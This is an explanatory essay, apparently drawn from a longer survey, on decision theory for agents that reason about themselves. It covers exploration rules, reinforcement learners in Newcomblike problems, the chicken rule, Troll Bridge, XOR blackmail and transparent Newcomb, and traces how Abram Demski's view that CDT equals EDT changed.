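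If the environment may be unsafe, the agent might never experiment. Suppose the agent in the example also sees a 10% chance that the new act would end all its later payoffs, which are worth 500. The average loss is 50, so the agent never tries the act and never learns whether the danger is real.

### The costs of forced exploration

A rule that makes the agent try every act prevents this, but it also makes the agent try acts that really are fatal. In *Musings on Exploration* (2018), Appel's examples include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If each choice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a fatal experiment, the chance of at least one is 63% after 1,000 choices and over 99% after 5,000.

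Rare trials also give poor estimates. If an act has a probability of 1%, dividing by that probability turns an error of 0.001 into an error of 0.1.

Garrabrant notes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that an agent with an exploration rule can take the same act deliberately or because the rule forces it to, and that the effects may differ. The program may run for a different length of time, and other agents may find the act easier or harder to predict. This difference in predictability is why LIEDT takes both boxes against a predictor that can't foresee its exploration. If the environment responds to exploration itself, exploratory trials may give no information about what the deliberate act would do.

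Appel expects a maturing agent to remove its exploration rule and experiment only when it judges the act safe and informative. A very cautious agent might then believe forever that anything unusual leads to disaster. Appel suggests that such an agent could at first defer to a human when it suspects danger. Demski doubts that an agent would remove the rule if it recognized that its knowledge of alternatives depended on the rule.

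### What reinforcement learners settle on

Experience is all that some programs have. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study programs that keep an estimated value for each act. After taking an act and receiving a reward, the program moves its estimate towards that reward:

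new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. (In problems with several stages, it also adds the estimated value of what comes next.) It then mostly takes the act with the highest estimate.

In these environments, rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its acts. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a certain type of car always drives carefully, they may cut in front of it more often. An experiment in which each car chose its driving style at random each day would not reveal this effect.

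Their main theorem is that these programs can settle only on ratifiable policies, provided that the programs come to almost always take the highest-valued acts and their estimates become accurate. If some other act were better under the policy, a program that kept exploring would eventually discover this and change its policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the program takes one box but can't foresee the draw. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing 5 + 10p, so the policy as a whole earns

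p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The program would earn the most, 10, by always taking one box. But two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing under the same policy, so the program can settle only on two-boxing, which earns 5. It estimates the value of each act by averaging the rewards that followed it, so for a fixed policy its estimates approach conditional expectations. These equal the causal expectations, because the reward is the only thing in the environment that depends on which act is drawn. For these programs, then, experience leads to estimates on which conditional and causal expectations agree, as Demski's theorem about mixed strategies describes.

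A program that stops trying one of the acts only has to meet a weaker condition. The acts it still takes must have equal values, but the acts it has abandoned may have higher values. A program that only ever takes one box meets this condition. It earns 10 per round, and it keeps taking one box only because it never learns that two-boxing would earn 15.

Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, if the two cities are otherwise equally good, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each half the time. A program that takes its highest-valued act on all but a small proportion of rounds can't do that. Programs that choose more gradually, giving higher-valued acts higher probabilities, can sometimes reach such a policy. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so that the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds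 of the time. The programs reliably reached it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act problem in which the gradual programs almost surely never settle, because they move away from the only ratifiable policy.

Bell and colleagues note that learners in other studies assign values to policies instead of acts, and converge to the best policy they consider. In this Newcomb problem, that would mean one-boxing. Other environments base rewards on behaviour that a learner never displays. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The reward is 1 if the agent's actual action matches the simulated one and −1 if it doesn't, so the agent is rewarded for ignoring rewards.

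More recently, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses Newcomb's problem as a setting for learning agents and claims that both causal and evidential agents misrepresent its causal structure. This claim fits Bell and colleagues' version, where the policy determines the forecast and the single act does not affect it.

### The chicken rule

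*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that reasons about its own program can hardly avoid learning what it will do before it acts, even if it doesn't know every logical truth. This knowledge can make good acts look bad, and experience alone doesn't remove the difficulty.

Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs about what each act would yield. If it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing", it takes the $5. Finding the proof would make the statement true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false first part is true.

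Löb's theorem turns this circular reasoning into a proof. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. The agent can therefore find a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5.

The chicken rule blocks such proofs by making the agent immediately take any act that it proves it won't take. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it take the $10, so a consistent system contains no such proof. An agent whose logic is consistent therefore never applies the rule, although it can't be certain of this because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

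Demski's post *Troll Bridge* (2019) connects the rule with exploration through a series of similar rules:

- Take an act if you can prove that you won't take it.
- Take an act if you give it probability zero.
- Take an act if you give it a probability below epsilon.
- Take an act at random with probability epsilon.

The first two rules keep every act logically possible so the agent can reason about each one. The last two are the kinds of exploration described earlier. Some agents that search for proofs need no separate rule. If the proof system proves that such an agent won't take an act, it can also prove that the act would have wonderful results, and the agent then takes the act.

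### Troll Bridge

Demski credits Eisenstat with the results in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, which is worth 10, and staying on its own side is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10 to the agent, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, this means that the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. (An earlier form, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. One act pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't, and the other pays 5.)

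The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic. It looks for proofs of what each act yields, takes the act with the best result it can prove, and stays put if there is a tie. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can prove S as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Given its program, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
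3. Arithmetic can also verify that the agent crosses, since its choice is the result of a finite calculation. It therefore proves that the agent gets −10 and that it gets 10 or 0, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross the bridge. Its caution is understandable, because it acts only on what it can prove and can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed, because the agent is reasoning as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

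The mistake is more serious in the next version, because the agent could weigh the risk. The agent follows EDT and assigns probability 1 to whatever it proves. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

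Suppose again that S is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of S, so if crossing had a positive probability, edt(cross) would be −10 and the agent would have stayed. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. Thus if S is provable, S is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent proves S. It then gives crossing an expectation of −10 and stays.

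If the agent thought there was one chance in a million of an explosion, crossing should be worth 9.99998. But the proof doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about the reliability of its logic or on the size of the loss, so the agent would refuse to cross even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to Demski, an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross deliberately for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the proof and stops. He leaves out the details of this case, so it has less support than the other two.

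### Whether the problem is fair

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that if the agent would cross only after proving that crossing was safe, and such a proof would show that its logic was broken, then it should not cross. Demski replies that a chess player has to work out what follows from a move before deciding whether the move is foolish. A player who assumed that only a madman would make the move, and that the madman would then play badly, might reject a good move because of that assumption alone.

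The proof also depends on details of the agent's program, such as what it does in a tie. Demski replies that one can change the troll to suit the agent. For example, if the agent crosses in a tie, the troll can punish that too.

Appel argued in *Musings on Exploration* that a troll that punishes exploration is unfair, because exploring is how agents run controlled trials. One could invent a similar troll for almost any learner, including a person who crosses because she feels like doing something unusual. Demski agrees about ordinary reinforcement learners. One that starts out pessimistic crosses only to explore, gets blown up and learns to stay away, while one that starts out optimistic crosses deliberately and keeps being rewarded. Demski thinks Troll Bridge is important because the logical agent refuses to cross, whatever its initial beliefs, although it could cross safely.

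He calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". In both stories, an act is evidence of a hidden defect that would also cause harm, so an agent that treats its act as an observation avoids the act. The smoking robots lacked information about their desires, but the agent at the bridge goes wrong by following a valid proof about itself. It can't just drop the chicken rule, because the false proofs about the $5 and $10 would then return.

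### Expectations that match without a common source

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that causal and conditional expectations should be equal, but that the agent shouldn't calculate the causal ones from the conditional ones. He describes an agent that chooses by its causal expectations, which happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying.

Suppose, as in the proof, that S is provable. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing would then fall to −10, but its causal expectation could stay at 10, because nothing forces that expectation to follow the proof. The agent would then cross because crossing looked best, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. S would be false despite being provable, so the step from "S is provable" to "S is true" fails. Löb's theorem therefore no longer applies, and the agent has no proof that crossing is bad.

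Without that proof, the conditional expectation of crossing can also be 10. The two expectations would then differ only in the hypothetical case where S is proved, so a bookmaker who bets on actual differences between them could not exploit the agent. An EDT agent can't use a different expectation in that case, because it chooses by the conditional one, which falls when S is proved. This is why Demski prefers a causal agent whose expectations match the conditional ones to an agent that uses conditional expectations directly.

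The troll could instead punish anyone whose causal expectations differ from their conditional ones in that case. Demski replies that the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't reason as EDT does. Since EDT agents don't cross, nobody could cross safely, and refusing to cross would no longer look like a mistake.

An agent might also cross if its beliefs were less closely tied to its proofs. Eisenstat observed, for instance, that Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". Demski thinks this approach could be worth pursuing but finds it unprincipled so far, because improving the agent's logic would make its decisions worse.

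Demski's own proposal has no mechanism to make an agent's counterfactual expectations match its conditional ones. He stipulates the figures of 10 and 0, and in the repeated Newcomb problem an agent with free-standing counterfactuals may never learn to match them to its conditional expectations. He suggests adding constraints that would make the two converge through experience without forcing the counterfactuals to follow every proof.

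He also considers bets that the market refunds if the agent doesn't take the act, but whose prices don't have to follow a proof that the act has a particular result. The rival trader in the Newcomb market could then profit from being right. But to allow such bets, he would have to give up the usual formula for conditional probability even for acts with a positive probability, which he recognizes as radical. He had not worked out either version in detail when he wrote the post.

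## Predictors that respond to the agent's policy

An agent may never try an act because it expects a poor result. A predictor can also prevent an act by letting the agent reach a situation only if the agent will do something else there. The agent's payoff then depends on its policy, meaning what it would do in each situation it might face, including those that never arise. In such problems, agents following CDT and EDT can each correctly forecast the result of their own act and still choose differently.

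### XOR blackmail

In Demski's version of XOR Blackmail, a disaster strikes on 1% of rounds and costs the agent 2. A blackmailer can foresee both the disaster and whether the agent would pay if sent a letter demanding 1. He sends the letter if either the disaster will strike or the agent would pay, but not both (XOR is short for "exclusive or"). The agent knows this rule, and paying does not prevent the disaster.

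| Policy | Disaster (1% of rounds) | No disaster (99% of rounds) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses 2 | Letter, pays 1 | −1.01 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses 2 | No letter, loses nothing | −0.02 |

Suppose a letter has arrived. If the agent pays, there will be no disaster, so edt(pay) is −1. If it refuses, there will be one, so edt(refuse) is −2. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT treats the disaster as something the agent can't affect. If z is the probability of disaster given the letter, then

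cdt(pay) = −2z − 1

cdt(refuse) = −2z

Refusing is better by 1 whatever z is, so CDT recommends refusing.

Now consider an EDT agent that is certain it will pay. It knows that no disaster is coming, so z is 0 and both theories value paying at −1, which is what the agent gets. A CDT agent that is certain it will refuse knows that the disaster is coming, so z is 1 and both theories value refusing at −2, which is again correct. Each agent satisfies the equality of expectations, because the act it rejects has probability zero. But they choose differently, and *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* uses XOR blackmail to illustrate this gap. (The post has both agents expecting no disaster, but an agent that refuses after getting a letter should expect one.)

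Each side can claim that its agents do better. Among agents that have received a letter, those that pay lose 1 and those that refuse lose 2, which resembles the evidential argument that one-boxers end up richer. But among all agents, those that would pay lose about fifty times as much on average as those that would refuse. The disaster strikes both kinds equally often, and their policies affect only how often the blackmailer writes to them. Agents that would pay get a letter on 99% of rounds, and agents that would refuse get one on 1%.

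Before any letter came, an EDT agent would agree with this assessment and would give up as much as 0.99 per round to bind itself to refusing, but it would change its mind on opening the letter.

The equality of expectations holds for the CDT agent only because it is certain to refuse. Suppose exploration would make the agent pay on 1% of rounds, and the blackmailer foresees this. On 0.99% of all rounds, no disaster is coming and the blackmailer expects payment, so the agent gets a letter and pays. On another 0.99%, a disaster is coming and the blackmailer expects refusal, so the agent gets a letter and refuses. When a letter arrives, the agent should therefore think it equally likely that it will pay or refuse.

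| Act | Conditional expectation | Causal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1 | −2 |
| Refuse | −2 | −1 |

The two theories now disagree about both acts. Under Demski's betting argument, the agent would have to change its causal expectations, and if it changed them to match its conditional expectations, it would pay. If one also defined CDT's advice as the limit of its advice to agents that explore less and less, as Demski has considered, CDT would advise even agents that don't explore to pay, and the two theories would agree on the worse policy.

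### Why LICDT pays

LICDT, which rates an act by the payoffs it expects when it takes the act as exploration, was designed to avoid this mistake. Demski proves that it nonetheless comes to pay. The inductor takes in everything the agent observes, including the letter, so the agent compares two kinds of round:

1. A letter arrives and the agent explores by paying. The blackmailer's rule implies that there is no disaster, so the payoff is −1.
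2. A letter arrives and the agent explores by refusing. The rule implies that there is a disaster, so the payoff is −2.

Both kinds of round keep occurring, and the inductor's expectations approach −1 for paying and −2 for refusing. Once these expectations are accurate enough, the agent pays whenever a letter arrives and it isn't exploring. LIEDT, the agent based on EDT, also pays. If the agent explores each act on 1% of rounds, the second kind of round occurs only about once in 10,000. But the inductor doesn't need examples, since it can also deduce the payoff from the blackmailer's rule.

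Exploration misleads LICDT because LICDT sees only those of its experiments that the blackmailer selects. Suppose researchers toss a fair coin to decide which patients get a useless pill, but keep a patient's record only if exactly one of two things happened: the patient took the pill, or the patient died. In the remaining records, everyone who took the pill lived and everyone who didn't take it died, so the pill looks like a perfect cure even though it was assigned at random.

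Over all rounds, the disaster is equally common whether the agent would explore by paying or by refusing. Refusing and the disaster are correlated only among the rounds with letters, and LICDT conditions on the letter before it compares its acts. Its conclusion fits Demski's law of logical causality. Once the agent has the letter, it could infer from learning of a coming disaster that it was going to refuse, so under the law the disaster is an effect of refusing. A causal theorist would say that LICDT has mistaken a selection effect for a causal one.

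Demski adds, without proof, that both agents refuse if the blackmailer is fallible. This is true if he knows no more about their acts than they do, because the act is then no evidence about the disaster, but a fallible blackmailer who predicts well enough still gets paid. Suppose he always foresees the disaster and forecasts the agent's response with 99% reliability, whichever way it responds and whether or not it is exploring. If the agent gets a letter and refuses, the chance of disaster is 50%, because his mistakes on the many rounds without a disaster produce as many letters as the disasters do. The expected value is −1 for refusing and −1.0002 for paying, so both agents narrowly refuse. With 99.5% reliability, the chance of disaster given refusal is 67%, the expected value of refusing falls to about −1.34, and both agents pay.

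Because disasters are rare, the blackmailer has to be right about 99% of the time, whereas a predictor that is right 55% of the time can make these agents take one box in Demski's version of Newcomb's problem.

Demski later noticed that the result also depends on how the agent explores. Suppose the agent follows the rule against taking any act it is more than 98% sure it will take, and the disaster strikes on one round in 10,000. If the agent received a letter and paid on at least 2% of all rounds, it would be paying in response to at least 99.5% of its letters. Once it learned this, the rule would stop it from paying. The agent must therefore receive a letter and pay on fewer than 2% of rounds, and on most rounds the blackmailer foresees a refusal and sends nothing.

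This agent does well, but it refuses to pay because it is too confident that it will. Demski calls that reason "bonkers", and the same rule hurts the agent in the next problem.

### A full box that the agent can see

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are glass. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, the small box holds $100 and the large one holds either $1,000 or nothing. The predictor runs a perfect simulation in which the agent sees both boxes full. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills the large box for the real agent. Otherwise the real agent finds it empty and gets only the $100.

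Suppose the real agent sees that the large box is full. Since the predictor is perfect, the probability that the agent will take both boxes is zero, so edt(two-box) is undefined. (The post says here that one-boxing has probability zero, apparently by mistake.) The two acts can still be compared under CDT, because an intervention on the agent's act would not empty a box that is already full. Taking only the large box is worth $1,000 and taking both is worth $1,100, so according to CDT the agent should take both. An agent that reliably did so would never see a full box and would get $100 each time.

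Exploration normally prevents acts from having probability zero, but it can't do so here. If the agent is going to explore by taking both boxes, the predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. The agent therefore sees a full large box only on rounds when it will take that box alone, so it never observes what happens when it sees the large box full and takes both.

Demski shows that this can make LIEDT's choice depend on which trader is given most of the money in its inductor's market. If that trader bets that taking both boxes would be a disaster, the agent takes only the large box. If the trader instead bets that taking both would be wonderful, the agent tries to take both, and sees a full box only on rounds when it is about to explore by taking one. In the earlier choice between $5 and $10, exploration eventually bankrupted a trader who made false bets about the $10. Here neither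 trader ever loses, because the agent never takes both boxes when it sees a full one, so a bet on the result of taking both is void on every such round.

Suppose each agent explores by choosing the act it favors less on 1% of rounds, and ignore exploration when the large box is empty. The agent that favors taking one box averages $991 per round, and the agent that favors taking both averages $109. Yet whenever either agent sees a full box, it is almost certain that it will take only that box. The second agent's inductor can also learn the mathematical fact that the agent's program usually takes both boxes when given a full box as input. But this doesn't correct the agent's expectations, because the agent already treats what it sees as true.

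The rule against overconfidence makes the outcome worse, because the agent sees a full box only finitely many times and every box after that is empty. If it saw a full box infinitely often, its confidence that it would take only that box would approach 1. The rule would then make it take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this.

Demski thinks the agent should expect that if it were to take both boxes, it would not have been looking at a full box. The agent can't reach this conclusion by conditioning on what it sees, since it has already accepted that the box is full, and it can't learn it from exploration. He concludes that his arguments for matching causal expectations to conditional ones can't supply the right counterfactual here, and that any solution needs some other principle.

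One solution is for the agent to doubt what it sees, because it might be the simulated agent. Suppose it thinks this is 50% likely, cares only about how much the real agent gets, and expects the real agent to take only the large box if it is full. Taking only the large box then leads to $1,000 in either case. Taking both leads to $1,100 if the agent is real and $100 if it is simulated, for an average of $600, so even a causal agent would leave the small box. The probability of taking both is also no longer zero, since a simulated agent can see a full box and take both.

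Demski also suggests that the agent has more evidence than it uses. It could run its own program on the input "full box" to find out what it would do on a given round, then check what it received. On rounds when it would have taken both boxes, it would find the large box empty. The agent in XOR blackmail could use the same method to discover that disasters are equally common whatever it would do on receiving a letter. Demski had not managed to turn this idea into a working algorithm.

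### Whether these problems count

In October 2018, in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski replied that XOR blackmail should not count as a counterexample to his thesis. In his view, updateless decision theory (UDT) correctly refuses to pay, because it chooses the policy with the best average payoff before the agent takes its observations into account.

Demski contrasts XOR blackmail with the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor can simulate the agent in the exact situation it will face. In XOR blackmail, the blackmailer has to work out how the agent would respond to a letter even when he won't send one, so he in effect shows a copy of the agent a false letter. An agent that receives a letter should therefore either choose its response as part of a policy or doubt that the letter is real. Demski suspected that CDT and EDT would lead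 rational agents to the same acts outside problems that call for this kind of reasoning.

An obvious objection is that this protects the thesis by definition. If every problem where the two theories choose differently turns out to need some other theory, no example could count against their agreement.

The reply is less circular than this suggests, because one can identify the excluded problems without asking whether CDT and EDT disagree about them. They are the problems in which payoffs depend on what the agent would do in situations that don't arise. Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb is only 99% reliable. Both theories then recommend taking both boxes when the large one is full, because the agent can see that this pays $1,100 instead of $1,000. An agent that follows this advice averages $110, while one that would take only the large box when it is full averages $991. This problem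 is therefore excluded even though the theories agree about it. They disagree about the smoking robots, but that problem isn't excluded, because the hunter responds to the robots' type and not to what they would do.

Demski's later argument about changes of mind gives another reason to treat problems with these predictors separately. He argues that an EDT agent never wants to bind its later self to a different act if payoffs depend only on the acts the agent takes. He lists XOR blackmail and transparent Newcomb among the problems that his argument doesn't cover. XOR blackmail has to be excluded because the EDT agent there would give up 0.99 to keep its later self from paying the blackmailer.

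Even a principled exclusion narrows the thesis, and XOR blackmail is awkward to exclude. CDT recommends refusing to pay, as UDT does, by ordinary causal reasoning: paying doesn't prevent the disaster. If causal reasoning can find the right answer without choosing a policy in advance, it is hard to maintain that the only good expectations are those an agent could learn by conditioning or exploring. A defender of the thesis can answer that CDT is right here by luck, since the same kind of reasoning recommends taking both transparent boxes, which leaves the agent with $100. This is a fair criticism of CDT, but it does not show that CDT and EDT are the same theory.

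Demski later made a version of the objection himself. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he says he had kept his account of counterfactuals simple by "blaming all the hard problems on the difficulty of logical updatelessness". He had assumed that one could first work out how an agent should reason about the consequences of its acts, and deal separately with how it should choose a policy. When he questioned this assumption, he thought it was very likely wrong.

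### How Demski's view changed

*Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017) presents a theorem about mixed strategies whose causal network leaves out some interesting problems. This seemed acceptable at the time, because the expected defence was that nobody could explain where causal beliefs come from if an agent can't learn them by experiment. A note added later says that XOR blackmail soon cast doubt on this defence. The problem seems to have an intuitive causal structure that isn't just wishful thinking, and that differs from what an exploring EDT agent would learn. The note calls it "a counterexample-in-spirit", but leaves open where this notion of causality comes from and whether to trust it.

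The theorem's network can't represent the problem. Demski allows other things to depend on the agent's randomization only if they are effects of its act. The blackmailer foresees the act exactly, so the letter would have to come after the act in the network. But the agent reads the letter before choosing, so the letter would also have to come before the act. Arrows in both directions would form a cycle, which causal networks don't allow.

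In October 2018 he was again defending the thesis, replying that XOR blackmail calls for choosing a policy. In January 2019 he recalled that XOR blackmail had nearly made him give up his view about a year earlier, but that the change "didn't stick". He thought this might be because the problem doesn't force any act to have probability zero, and so shows less directly where his arguments fail.

He was also developing the bets against causal agents. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, published by January 2019, he used the bet on escaping Death to conclude that CDT should equal EDT, and that causality must therefore include logical correlations. But he said at the start of the post that he now interpreted the result differently. He also asked how much weight a Dutch book should carry, since both theories can lead an agent to act against its own earlier wishes but only CDT is open to this bet.

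Abram Demski stated the change explicitly in *CDT=EDT=UDT* on 13 January 2019. Transparent Newcomb had convinced him, because a perfect predictor can force an act to have probability zero however much the agent explores. He had also come to think that the betting argument led past his thesis to UDT. In that argument, the objection to CDT is that the agent's later choice conflicts with its earlier one. If such conflicts are a fault, the EDT agent that pays the blackmailer has the same fault, and UDT is designed to avoid it.

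Demski proposed instead that CDT, EDT and UDT might all agree if agents took into account that they could be in a simulation. The proposal drew on results by Jessica Taylor and Caspar Oesterheld, which combine CDT and EDT with different rules for assigning probabilities to one's own location. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that the equation in the post's title was wrong. UDT can coordinate an agent's choices across different observations, while the modified version of EDT can coordinate only choices made after the same observation, and the modified version of CDT can't ensure even that. Demski corrected the post. In an undated note at the top, he says he no longer endorses the direction it advocates, although he still accepts most of its specific observations.

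In his revised betting argument (2020), he returned to a weaker form of the original thesis, the equality of expectations. A causal agent that is certain to refuse the blackmailer meets this requirement.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski kept the requirement but, because of Troll Bridge, wanted agents to calculate the two expectations separately. *Understanding Trust* (2025), his paper with Hsia and Rapoport, studies versions of UDT, the theory to which he had earlier left the problem of XOR blackmail.
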